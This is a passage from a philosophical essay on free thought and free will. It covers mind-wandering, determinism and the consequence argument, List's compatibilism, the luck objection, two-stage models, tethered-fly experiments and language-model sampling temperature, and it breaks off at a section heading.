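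The question doesn't separate drifting from deliberate thought. A man who plans a speech while washing up is thinking about something other than what he is doing, but he is working hard at it. *Creativity*, a review of research on the unconscious side of creative work, lists "day dreaming", "spontaneous thought", "task-unrelated thought" and "stimulus independent thought" as alternative names for what researchers study. These aren't equivalent. The man's planning is unrelated to his task but isn't spontaneous, and the woman on the train has no task, so her thoughts can't be called task-unrelated.

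Kalina Christoff and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the important thing is how thoughts move, and that thought is spontaneous to the extent that nothing strongly constrains what comes to mind or what follows it. Some constraints are deliberate, as when a person keeps to the steps of a calculation. Others are automatic, such as a loud noise or a worry that won't go away. A man who lies awake going over an insult isn't trying to think about it, but his thoughts aren't spontaneous, because the insult keeps drawing them back. On this account, mind-wandering is more deliberately constrained than dreaming but less so than creative or goal-directed thinking.

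The philosopher Zachary Irving defines mind-wandering as *unguided attention*. Attention is guided if the person would notice it leaving its topic and feel pulled back. The mathematician in the bath feels that she has strayed from the proof when she starts thinking about dinner, but the woman on the train hasn't strayed from anything when she moves on from the kitchen to whether fish sleep. Irving wanted to explain why mind-wandering can seem purposeless even though it is so often about people's goals, such as an upcoming interview or an unpaid bill. He argues that a goal can supply the topic of a thought without guiding attention to stay on it.

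In 2018 the psychologist Paul Seli (not the philosopher George Seli) and colleagues argued that the varieties of mind-wandering share only a family resemblance, so researchers should say which variety they are measuring instead of seeking a single definition. Christoff and colleagues objected that this would make the term too loose to be useful. Irving's definition is the most helpful of these for deciding whether thinking is action, because it depends directly on whether the thinker is steering. Under that definition, however, 46.9% can't be read as the share of waking thought that nobody steers.

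Unguided thought might nevertheless be useful. Benjamin Baird and colleagues (2012) had people list unusual uses for everyday objects, then tested them again. One group spent the break between tests on an easy task, spotting a known target. A second did a harder task, judging whether each item matched the one before it. A third sat quietly, and a fourth had no break. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* reports that only the group with the easy task improved. *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* adds that this group also reported much more mind-wandering than the others.

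But the experimenters assigned people to tasks, not to mind-wandering, so the easy task may have helped in some other way. They also measured mind-wandering with a questionnaire afterwards. Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane instead interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about. In three studies, how often people's minds wandered during the break didn't predict how creative they were after it. *Propensity or diversity?*, a later study of the same effect, calls the evidence inconsistent. It also describes an earlier meta-analysis, by Sio and Ormerod, in which easy tasks during a break tended to help more than rest or demanding tasks. An easy task during a break may well help, but it is much less clear that mind-wandering is the reason.

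Even if Baird and colleagues were right, their result would fit Strawson's view as well as anyone else's. The participants had set their minds to the problem before the break, and the ideas then came by themselves.

### Metzinger's case that control is the exception

In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Thomas Metzinger (2013) claims that people lack what he calls mental autonomy for roughly two thirds of their conscious lives. He bases this on research into dreaming and mind-wandering. In his view, most conscious thought happens in a person without her doing it, a little like breathing.

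Metzinger defines mental autonomy as the ability to control the contents of one's mind in a goal-directed way. *Spontaneous Cognition and Epistemic Agency in the Cognitive Niche* sets out the two abilities he has in mind, control of attention and control of deliberate thought. The crucial part of his definition, which *Why does the mind wander?* quotes, is that an autonomous thinker has a veto. She knows she can suspend or end whatever is going on in her mind, though she doesn't have to do so.

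This standard is much less demanding than Strawson's. The man looking for animals chose none of the names, but he meets the standard throughout because he could have stopped at any time. Someone in an ordinary dream doesn't meet it, since she doesn't know she is dreaming.

The daydreamer is harder to classify. If a voice announces her station, her thoughts about fish will stop at once, so it seems she could have stopped them all along. Metzinger can reply that the announcement stopped them, and that she couldn't have done so herself until something made her notice her mind was wandering. That is plausible when people drift off without realising. But people also gaze out of train windows on purpose, aware that they could read a book instead, and by Metzinger's own definition they keep their autonomy. How much of conscious life lacks autonomy therefore depends on how much mind-wandering goes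 unnoticed. Asking people whether they are thinking about something else doesn't settle that, so "two thirds" is best treated as a rough guess.

A smaller figure would still be a problem for the view that free thought must be controlled, because a daydreamer thinks freely with little or no control over her thoughts.

### The Weather Watchers

The daydreamer can still act, and will do so at the next station. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagined thinkers who never could. The Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and take a great interest in the weather. They can't move or signal, and have no disposition to do so. A paralysed person, by contrast, may still try to move, and would succeed if her nerves recovered. A Weather Watcher can hope for sunshine without being inclined to do anything about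 it.

Strawson was arguing against a view common among *functionalists*, who define mental states by what they do, including their effects on behaviour. On that view, wanting sunshine is at least partly a disposition to act in ways that would get it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against this view of wanting. He is less satisfied with Strawson's alternative, a close tie between wanting and feelings of pleasure and displeasure, because he can't find an argument for it.

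A functionalist might insist that the Watchers do have dispositions, because if one of them had legs and a switch that controlled the clouds, she would walk over and press it. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against making the conditions for a disposition so broad. If "she would bring it about if she could" is enough, every desire automatically comes with a disposition, and the claim that desires are dispositions tells us nothing about them.

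A deeper objection is that the Watchers' thoughts wouldn't be *about* anything. Suppose a certain thought occurs to a Watcher whenever dark clouds gather. It might be the thought that rain is coming, that the sky is dark, or that the afternoon will be cold. With a farmer, we could tell which by whether she brings in the washing, lights a lamp or fetches a coat. A Watcher does nothing that would let us tell. According to the objection, without any link to action there is no fact, known or unknown, about which thought it is.

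An obvious reply is that the difference could show up elsewhere in her mind. If she thinks that rain is coming, she will be surprised when the clouds pass over and leave the ground dry, and she may expect the river to rise. The objector can then ask what makes *those* states about rain and rivers. The Watcher sees the clouds and feels the rain, so her senses connect her thoughts to the weather. The objector would have to show that thoughts *also* need a connection through action, not just that ours have one. A separate objection is that such a creature may be unable to evolve, since beliefs that never affect behaviour offer no obvious evolutionary advantage.

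If the Watchers are possible, they cannot act on their surroundings, yet they might think as freely as anyone. They may also act mentally. A Watcher who wants to remember last spring's great storm can ask herself what the weather was like the week before, just as Mele does with his dinner. To imagine a thinker with no agency of any kind, we would have to remove this ability too, leaving her permanently daydreaming. Even then, she might conclude from the clouds that it will rain, and Hieronymi would count that as activity because she has settled a question for a reason. If she could not do this either, she would have only a stream of images and moods, and it is doubtful whether they would still make sense to her as thoughts.

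## Does determinism rule out free thought?

People have close control over some of their thinking, such as silently counting to ten, and hardly any over some of it, such as daydreaming. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before they were born fixed all of their thinking. Many philosophers think nobody would then be free. Their best-known argument is about actions, and it is less obvious what it implies about thoughts.

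### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen gave the argument its standard form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, quotes a version by Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics, which runs roughly like this:

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together entail every truth about the future.
2. We have no control over the past.
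3. We have no control over the laws of nature.
4. The past and the laws entail our actions.
5. So we have no control over our actions.

Suppose a woman orders tea at noon. If determinism is true, she could have ordered coffee only if the past or the laws of nature had been different, and she can't change either.

The conclusion needs a rule that carries lack of control from the premises to whatever follows from them. Van Inwagen wrote N*p* for "*p* is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". His rule was:

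From N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about the fact that an explosion would kill everyone, then nobody has a choice about everyone dying.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to van Inwagen's rules. A man has a coin in his pocket and never tosses it, though he could. He had no choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, since he couldn't have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. The rules then imply that he had no choice about the fact that it landed neither way, but he could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted this and repaired the argument with a stricter meaning for N. In the new sense, nobody has a choice about *p* only if nothing anyone could have done might have made *p* false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because a toss might have produced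 heads. The past and the laws still seem to be beyond anyone's choice, so the counterexample doesn't show that the tea drinker had a choice.

Compatibilists who think she could have ordered coffee usually deny that the past or the laws are fixed in the sense the argument needs. Many philosophers find this denial unacceptable, as *No easy compatibilism* points out. Ismael tries to make it easier to accept. According to Evans, Ismael thinks people imagine that the laws push events along because they have felt pushing and pulling in their own bodies. On this view, physics contains no such compulsion, and determinism is only a logical relation between the states of the world at different times. The laws describe patterns in what happens, and our actions contribute to those patterns.

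Ismael is right that the laws don't push anyone, but the argument depends only on the claim that the woman can't do anything that would require different laws. That claim is less obvious than it looked if the laws just summarise everything that happens, including her order. I still expect most people to find it odd that her order helps determine, however slightly, what the laws of nature are.

The argument applies equally to thoughts, so if it is sound, nobody controls what they think. But people would lose less control over thought than over action, because they never had that kind of control over much of their thinking. The man who listed animals beginning with "g" didn't choose to think of "gecko", and the mathematician couldn't help believing her theorem once she saw the proof. If the argument is sound, though, the man also didn't control what he did on purpose, such as switching from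 zoo animals to farm animals.

Determinism doesn't threaten freedom of thought, because thoughts, like speech, can have all the marks of freedom even if earlier events caused every one of them. The state of the universe a billion years ago isn't a stimulus in the railway carriage, even if it eventually led to the thought of the grandmother's kitchen.

### Can a determinist have reasons for determinism?

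Some philosophers think determinism would undermine thought more than anything else, because nobody could then believe anything for a reason. Epicurus remarked that a man who says everything happens by necessity can't criticise someone who denies it, since by his own account the denial also happens by necessity. J. R. Lucas argued in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970) that if determinism were true, we should treat the determinist's arguments as conditioned reflexes, not as arguments.

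Robert Lockie gave a more developed version in *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018). In outline:

1. A belief is justified only if the believer has reasoned as she ought to.
2. "Ought" implies "can", so claims about how she ought to reason apply only if she could have reasoned differently.
3. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have reasoned differently.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody's beliefs are justified, including a belief in determinism.

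This argument is meant to show that nobody could be justified in believing determinism. That would be a problem for determinists, even though it wouldn't show that determinism is false.

The usual reply is that a process can have causes and also respond to evidence. Every step inside a working calculator has a physical cause, yet it shows 56 for 7 × 8 and would show 63 for 7 × 9. A broken calculator stuck on 56 is just as deterministic and also gives the right answer to 7 × 8, but its answer doesn't depend on what someone types. A woman who believes in determinism because she swallowed a pill is like the stuck calculator. If she believes in it because of the evidence, and would have changed her mind had the evidence been different, she is like the working one.

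This is enough to answer Lucas. Elizabeth Anscombe made a related point in 1948 against C. S. Lewis, who had argued that beliefs with purely natural causes couldn't be rational. She replied that explaining how someone came to believe something doesn't settle whether they have good grounds for believing it.

The calculator example isn't enough to answer Lockie, because a calculator has no justified beliefs. Engineers built it to match arithmetic, and it doesn't see anything as a reason. But the ability to do otherwise doesn't seem to be what it lacks. If we added a part that sometimes made it show a different answer, perhaps by genuine chance, it would be no closer to having reasons.

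The weak point in Lockie's argument is the second premise. If "ought implies can" is true, someone who ought to reason well must be able to reason well. Anyone who does reason well meets this condition, and the principle doesn't require that she could also have reasoned badly. Susan Wolf has defended a similar asymmetry in ethics, where blame, unlike praise, requires the ability to do otherwise. So the argument may show that people who reason badly in a deterministic world are excused, since they couldn't have done better, but it gives no reason to think that people who reason well are unjustified.

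### List's three conditions for free will

If the consequence argument is a threat to free will and not to free thought, it matters how much free will requires. In a survey that List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Many of them drop the requirement that a free person could have done otherwise. Christian List keeps it and still thinks free will is compatible with determinism in physics. He sets three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and, together, sufficient:

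- *Intentional agency.* The system acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* Its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

A sleepwalker who breaks a vase fails these conditions, while someone who breaks it in a planned act of revenge normally meets them.

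Philosophers who doubt that a free choice requires alternatives often mention Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Daniel Dennett accepted that Luther couldn't have done otherwise and still counted the choice as free. List thinks Luther could have recanted but wasn't prepared to abandon his values.

List tests for causal control with two questions. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote "yes". Would she have kept it down if she hadn't intended to vote that way? Would she still have raised it, with the same intention, if the circumstances had been slightly different? If both answers are yes, her intention made the difference, rather than the exact state of her neurons, because she would also have raised her arm if they had fired in a slightly different pattern.

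List uses the conditions mainly to ask about machines, but they apply to anyone.

### How a deterministic brain could leave a choice open

If physics is deterministic, the condition of alternative possibilities seems impossible to meet. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) replies that "possible" means different things at different levels of description.

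Let *a* and *b* be two complete physical states of a man and his surroundings. They differ only in the positions of a few molecules, so his state of mind, M, is the same in both. He is wondering whether to walk home or take the bus. The laws of physics, which we can write as a function *f*, take each state to exactly one successor:

f(a) = a′ and f(b) = b′

Another function, *m*, gives the mental description that goes with each physical state. In a′ he decides to walk (W), and in b′ he decides to take the bus (B):

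m(a) = m(b) = M, m(a′) = W, m(b′) = B

At the physical level, nothing is open. From *a*, only a′ can follow. To find out what can follow from M, we collect the successors of every physical state that realises it:

{ m(f(s)) : m(s) = M } = { W, B }

Even if the physical world is deterministic, two different decisions may both be possible given a person's state of mind. Determinism carries over from the physical level to the mental level only if any two physical states that share a mental description are always followed by states that also share one, and physical determinism doesn't guarantee that.

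The baker's transformation has this feature as well. "The point is in the left half" describes both 0.00… and 0.01…, and the next step leaves one on the left and moves the other to the right. List doesn't think the point has free will, since a point has no beliefs or desires and controls nothing. The model is meant only to show that determinism in physics doesn't rule out alternatives at the level of agency.

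### Is the openness only ignorance?

The obvious objection is that the man is in either state *a* or state *b*, and that state already determines what he will do. On this view, both decisions seem open to us only because we don't know which state he is in.

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, illustrates this with a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surface around the slit. The descriptions "an atom has been fired" and "the machine is ready" leave both colours open, so on List's account the green light could have come on even when the red one did. Suppose a detector now measures each atom's velocity after release, and long experience has shown which velocities lead to which colour. Once the detector shows that a particular atom will pass through, it is hard to still say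 that this atom could have turned on the green light.

Wright makes the same point about people. Someone in London thinks on Friday night that she could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but she stays at home to work. If determinism is true, the atoms of her body were always going to be in London on Saturday. She can't go to Manchester without her body, so it seems she couldn't have gone.

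List replies that we should use theories of human behaviour, rather than facts about particles, to decide whether people have choices. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them. Our best theories of human behaviour, from everyday psychology to economics, require choices between alternatives, so we have the same kind of reason to believe in such choices. He told Wright in correspondence that questions about responsibility also belong at the level of agency, because nobody discusses responsibility in the language of particle physics.

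I think List is right that the openness doesn't just reflect ignorance, because someone who knew the man's physical state perfectly would still agree that M is compatible with both decisions. But incompatibilists asked whether *this man*, as he was at that moment, could have taken the bus, and List says only that people in his state of mind sometimes do.

Wright also sees a gap between explaining a practice and justifying it. An anthropologist may need to mention belief in gods to explain an ancient ritual, but that doesn't show that there were any gods. Similarly, economists may need to assume that people have alternatives to explain what they buy, but that doesn't show that people have the kind of control that would make blame fair. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further and argues that determinism carries up to the level of agency in a simple probabilistic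 model based on assumptions List is committed to.

There is also some tension between List's conditions. While both decisions are open, the man's mental state M doesn't explain which one he will make, because it is the same either way. Once he has formed the intention to walk, it makes the difference to what his legs do. But the position of a few molecules made the difference to which intention he formed. From the mental level that looks just like chance, so List, like people who believe in genuine chance, has to explain why the decision is the man's own.

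Neither the daydreamer's thought nor the mathematician's would meet all three of List's conditions, although both are good examples of free thinking. The daydreamer has alternatives, since thinking of the kitchen could have led to many things other than fish, but no intention of hers controls which thought comes next. The mathematician's grasp of the proof makes the difference to what she believes, but given that grasp, she has no alternative to believing the theorem. These examples suggest that free thought needn't involve free will, even on a fairly undemanding account of it. They aren't a criticism of List, since he was defining free will rather than free thought.

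### Is physics deterministic at all?

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that determinism is false, and that philosophers have therefore wasted a great deal of effort on it. Their argument has two parts, one about very small things and the other about everyday objects.

For small things, the case against determinism relies on quantum mechanics. A particle can't have a perfectly precise position and momentum at the same time, so there is no complete list of exact facts to which the laws could apply. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum systems change, has a unique solution, but that solution gives probabilities for what an observer would find. Which result occurs seems to be a matter of chance.

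Many philosophers accept this but expect the chance to disappear in anything as large as a brain. Potter and colleagues call the arguments for this "Las Vegas arguments", because what happens in the quantum realm is supposed to stay there. One is that classical physics has proved that large objects behave deterministically. Potter and colleagues reply, drawing on the historian Marij van Strien, that determinism was never a result of classical physics and had become more of a working assumption by the late nineteenth century. A second argument appeals to decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings removes quantum interference. But decoherence doesn't explain why one outcome occurs and not another. A third is that small random events might average out, as they do in a gas at a steady temperature. Potter and colleagues accept this for simple systems but deny it for chaotic ones.

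Their positive argument about large objects concerns chaotic systems. The present state of such a system fixes its future only if that state is exact to infinitely many decimal places. Following the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin, they argue that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so the later decimal places don't exist. In the baker's transformation, the point's position would have, say, only ten definite digits. The first ten readings would be fixed, but nothing would fix the eleventh until it happened.

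Edward Lorenz found this kind of sensitivity in the 1960s. He restarted a computer weather simulation with slightly rounded numbers, and after a while the new run had nothing in common with the old one. More recent simulations of three black holes have shown sensitivity to differences smaller than the Planck length, which Potter and colleagues describe as the smallest possible division of space. They argue that brains are chaotic too. A large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second, each slightly indefinite.

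Potter and colleagues therefore hold that the present is slightly indefinite everywhere and that the future is more indefinite the further ahead one looks. They reject the idea that the brain runs deterministically until a stray quantum event changes its course, and they see little evidence that a single ion can sway a decision. On this view, the existence of alternatives needs no special explanation, and the hard question is how an organism manages to do what it wants when so much else could happen.

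The case against determinism is weaker than they make it sound. They write that Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden variables, meaning unknown facts that would fix each quantum result. Given standard assumptions, the theorem rules out only *local* hidden variables, which don't allow anything to act instantly at a distance. David Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics gives up locality and predicts the same experimental results. They also dismiss the many-worlds interpretation, which is deterministic, because it doesn't explain why only one possibility occurs in the universe we experience. Its defenders would say that every possibility occurs, but an observer inside one branch sees only one.

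The argument from finite information doesn't succeed on its own either. The Mersenne twister stores fewer than 20,000 binary digits, yet they determine every output in its long sequence. A universe with a finite amount of information could likewise follow a fixed rule from one state to the next. Finite information leaves the future open only if the laws need infinitely many digits to determine a unique outcome. The equations of classical mechanics do, but they may only approximate a rule that needs finitely many.

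Other critics accept the physics, at least for the sake of argument, but question whether indeterminism helps make choices free. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* responds to a companion paper in which Potter and Mitchell defend free will against the charge that undetermined choices are just luck. It objects that, on their own view, an organism gains control by constraining the indeterminacy in its parts, so the indeterminacy doesn't make the choice any more the organism's own. It is also hard to see why anyone would want the power to choose against everything in her character, wishes and deliberation.

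Potter and colleagues answer that the laws governing small things must leave some outcomes undetermined, or the way an organism is organised could have no influence of its own. But a calculator's organisation affects what it displays, even though engineers make its parts behave as deterministically as they can. Whether chance might help a thinker in some other way is a separate question. If physics is indeterministic, the consequence argument does not apply to the actual world, but it doesn't follow that anyone has more control than they would have in a deterministic one.

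### Why nobody can always foresee her own decisions

Even in a deterministic world, a person deliberating usually can't tell what she will decide. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, argued in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012) that this isn't just a human weakness. His argument relies mainly on a proof by contradiction of the kind Alan Turing used in 1936.

A decider is anything that takes in a question and works out a "yes" or "no". A perfect forecaster would be a program that could take a description of any decider and any question, and output the decision before the decider reached it. If one existed, an engineer could build a decider that runs the forecaster on its own description and the question it was given, then decides the opposite of the forecast. The forecast would be wrong, so no perfect forecaster exists.

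Lloyd also used a later theorem about how many steps a computation takes. Roughly, if deciders may take up to T steps to decide, any method that correctly predicts all of them must sometimes take about T steps too. So even without any randomness, there is no general shortcut, and a decider may have to go through the deliberation to learn what it will decide.

The theorem holds only "in general", so some decisions can still be foreseen. For example, List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, which both he and his friends can predict. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so an outsider who ran an exact copy of a decider on a faster machine could know the answer first.

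Unpredictability does not amount to freedom either. The contrary decider follows one simple rule and has only two possible outputs. The weather is hard to predict, but it doesn't make decisions. List's choice of drink is predictable but no less free, because his friends can predict it by understanding his reasons for choosing.

Lloyd's result applies particularly well to thinking, because someone who could foresee the conclusion of her own reasoning without doing the reasoning would already have the conclusion. Galen Strawson took our inability to intend new thoughts in advance as evidence that they merely happen to us. Lloyd's argument suggests another explanation, since even a decider that works everything out for itself would be unable to intend its new thoughts in advance.

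Being unable to predict one's own decisions may also explain why choices feel uncaused. Lloyd proposed a short test based on this idea. He thought a system is likely to *believe* that it has free will if it makes decisions, reasons about them in a way that can refer back to itself, and can model its own behaviour at least in part, but cannot predict its decisions in advance.

This line of thought goes back at least to Spinoza, who held that people think themselves free because they are aware of their actions but ignorant of the causes. In the modern version, the brain keeps a simplified model of itself, which includes a self that wants things and decides but leaves out nearly all the machinery that produces the wanting and deciding. When a person looks for the origin of a choice, she can trace it only as far as this self, so the choice seems to begin there. This would explain why people feel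 less responsible for a sharp remark when they learn that they were hungry, and why a complete account of the causes seems to leave them with no choice at all.

The view is plausible, though hard to test. If it is right, people would have the feeling whether or not their choices had causes, which is one more reason not to rely on the feeling as Descartes did. But the view doesn't show that nobody really chooses. A person can be wrong about where her decisions come from and still make them for good reasons, just as someone who can't explain how she remembers a name may still remember it correctly.

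## What does randomness contribute?

If determinism is true, the distant past settles every choice. Letting chance settle some choices instead might not make people free, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* cautions that "it is far from obvious how indeterminism would help". Thought raises a similar puzzle. A mind that always ran through the same ideas in the same order wouldn't be very free, and a program that strings random words together is no freer.

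### The luck objection

A choice settled by chance seems no more the chooser's own than one settled by the past. Philosophers call this the luck objection to *libertarianism*, the view that people have free will and that free will requires indeterminism. Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* gives the example of Maddy, who gets up from a comfortable couch to fetch a beer but almost decides not to. If nothing about Maddy determined whether she would get up, it seems to be luck that she did.

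Peter van Inwagen illustrated the objection with a thought experiment. Alice hesitates between lying and telling the truth, and tells the truth. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and lets it run again. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the figures he invented for this story in 2000, in which Alice tells the truth in 493 of 1,001 replays and lies in the other 508. Anyone watching would conclude that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. The first run started from the same state, so its outcome must have been a matter of chance too.

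Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined choices from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free. Suppose a surgeon gave Alice an implant that made her lie or tell the truth depending on whether an atom decayed. Nobody would hold her responsible for the result. Libertarians have to explain how her own undetermined choice differs from the implant's output.

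One could reply that there is a fact about what Alice would freely do in exactly those circumstances. Robert Hartman points out that she would then do the same thing in every replay. But it is hard to see how there could be such a fact if neither her character nor anything else about the situation settles what she would do.

Another reply is that Alice acts for a reason whichever way she goes, honesty in some replays and self-interest in others. William James imagined a similar replay in an 1884 lecture. He walks home by one street, the powers that govern the universe wipe out the last ten minutes, and he walks home by another. James thought the two choices would look equally rational. That seems right, so an undetermined choice needn't be irrational. But Alice had both reasons in every replay, so they can't explain why she told the truth *rather than* lied. The lack of an explanation matters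 when we want to blame someone for lying, though it hardly matters when the choice is between two streets.

### Two-stage models

Chance might do less harm if it came before the choice. In two-stage models, a partly random process supplies options or considerations, and the agent then selects among them. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, traces the idea to James and compares it to mutation and selection in evolution. He calls the first stage "free" and the second "willed".

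Daniel Dennett worked out a version in 1978. In his model, considerations occur to a person partly by chance, and she dismisses some as irrelevant and reasons from the rest to a decision. Martin Heisenberg, a neurobiologist who studies flies, extended the idea to animals in 2009. He argued that a creature can be free without being conscious of its decisions, as long as it generates its own actions. Kevin Mitchell, who wrote with Potter about agency in organisms, defends a similar model in his book *Free Agents* (2023). He thinks that noise in the nervous system helps new ideas occur to people, who then choose between them based on their goals.

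Suppose Alice will tell the truth if she remembers how much her friend relies on her word, and will lie if she doesn't. She has an even chance of remembering in that minute. Over 1,001 replays she will lie about half the time, much as in van Inwagen's story. But here each result can be explained, because chance affects only whether she remembers, and she then always does what the considerations in her mind support.

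This is an improvement, but it doesn't get rid of the luck. The Alice who lies can complain that the thought of her friend didn't come to her. She has some influence over this, since she could have asked herself who the lie would hurt, just as the man listing animals pictured a zoo to bring more names to mind. But whether she thinks to ask may also be a matter of chance.

The model also doesn't satisfy some libertarians. Once the considerations have come to mind, only one decision can follow, so Alice has no alternatives at the moment of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incompatibilists disagree about where in the process indeterminism has to occur. The philosopher Robert Kane places it in the struggle to decide, so the luck objection again applies in full.

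Two-stage models don't need fundamental chance either. Dennett, a compatibilist, has argued that a merely unpredictable source would work just as well. If Alice's considerations came from something like a seeded random-number generator, she would consider the same range of things and reason about them in the same way. Only someone who already thought that free will required indeterminism would see a difference.

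Real brains may not keep the two stages separate, because chance may affect the selection as well as the options. Rolls (2012), in *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making*, shows that in networks of neurons that make decisions, random variation in firing before the evidence arrives can influence the network's decision. *There Is No Free Won't* suggests that background fluctuations in the cortex may partly cause decisions to hold back from an action.

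### Tethered flies

It makes sense to look for the first stage in animals with small brains, because experimenters can control nearly everything they sense. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to small copper hooks and hung each one in the middle of a plain white cylinder. The flies beat their wings but couldn't go anywhere, and a sensor recorded how hard they tried to turn left or right. In the main group of 13 flies, nothing a fly did changed what it saw. If a fly's brain only turned input into output, with no noise, its behaviour should have been constant.

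In fact the flies kept making sudden turns throughout the 30 minutes. Maye and colleagues wanted to know whether this was just noise, so they compared the intervals between turns with those from several random processes:

- The simplest has a constant chance of a turn at every instant, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies had too many long intervals to fit this.
- In a more complicated process, the rate of turning also drifts at random. This produced long intervals like the flies' own. But when Maye and colleagues shuffled the order of a fly's intervals, a measure of the pattern in the sequence changed significantly, and shuffling the output of the random process had no such effect. How long a fly waited therefore depended partly on its earlier turns.
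- A cascade of random processes, each driving the next, came closer but still had weaker long-range correlations than the flies.

Maye and colleagues also used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, which allow small differences to have disproportionate effects, forecast the turning better than linear ones. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic but unstable process, with some noise added. They couldn't identify this process, and a simulated agent built from three nonlinear generators could be tuned to turn like a fly or to show the same nonlinear signature, but not both at once.

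Later work supports the basic finding. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) reanalysed fly data with different measures and also rejected the idea that flies without stimuli behave randomly (*Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*). Reynolds, Jones and colleagues (2015) looked for a common pattern of spontaneous activity in honeybees and several species of moth (*Evidence for a pervasive 'idling-mode' activity template in flying and pedestrian insects*).

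Maye and colleagues confusingly call the flies' behaviour "indeterministic" when they mean that it is unpredictable, like the baker's transformation. They allow that the processes behind the behaviour may be fully deterministic. Robots can also be unpredictable. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes a purely deterministic mechanism that makes robots' behaviour so varied that an observer can't identify the source of the variation.

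### Do flies have a little free will?

Brembs, who co-wrote the fly study, thinks free will is a biological trait that animals have to different degrees. His argument starts from the fact that predictable animals get eaten. Many fish flee from a sudden disturbance in the water by bending away from it. The tentacled snake exploits this by disturbing the water with the rear of its body, so that the fish darts straight into its mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch because the angle at which it runs from a puff of air varies widely.

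Brembs also argues that brains control how variable behaviour is. When experimenters heat a tethered fly every time it tries to turn left, it learns to make fewer left turns. People and other animals become more variable in new situations and less so with practice. Such control is good evidence that variability isn't just a malfunction.

Behaviour also varies within the same individual, not just between individuals. The geneticist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube with a light at the other, and most but not all of them ran to the light. He then separated the flies that had run from those that hadn't and tested each group again. The same percentage ran in both groups.

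Brembs accepts a two-stage model of free will, with variable behaviour as the first stage. He doesn't claim that variability alone is enough. Nobody is responsible for the harm they do during an epileptic seizure, however unpredictable their movements are.

But he also relies on the idea that a free agent could have done otherwise, and writes that "leeches and flies could and can behave differently in identical environments". The consequence argument is about what someone could do given the entire state of the world, including her own brain. A fly's surroundings in a plain white cylinder stay the same from one minute to the next, but the state of its brain changes. The experiments therefore show that present stimuli don't control flies, but they don't show whether a fly could have done anything else.

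The flies' turns are stimulus-free in much the same sense as human speech, but a tethered fly can do little more than turn left or right. Spontaneity seems to be much older and more common than free thought.

### Turing's roulette wheel and the temperature setting

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing accepted that a machine imitating a brain would have to appear to have free will. He suggested creating this appearance by making the machine's behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that the machine didn't need such a source of randomness, because it is easy to design one that seems random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. A year earlier, he had remarked that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, but that he wouldn't use the phrase himself.

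Language models usually have a random element of this kind. The network gives each possible next token a score, z, and a setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how the scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all the tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With three possible tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the results are:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
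|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always taking the top token, which involves no randomness, is called *greedy decoding*. As T grows, the three probabilities approach one third each.

Raising the temperature makes the model choose low-scoring tokens more often, whether they scored low because they were unusual or because they made no sense. It doesn't change how the tokens rank. Longer texts are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being sensible, a passage of 100 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no mistakes. At 98% per token, that chance falls to about 13%, although the model may recover from some of its mistakes.

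People sometimes call temperature the "creativity parameter". Max Peeperkorn and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by having a language model write stories at different temperatures. Stories written at higher temperatures tended to be slightly more novel, but temperature was more strongly linked to incoherence.

### Adding the noise at the start

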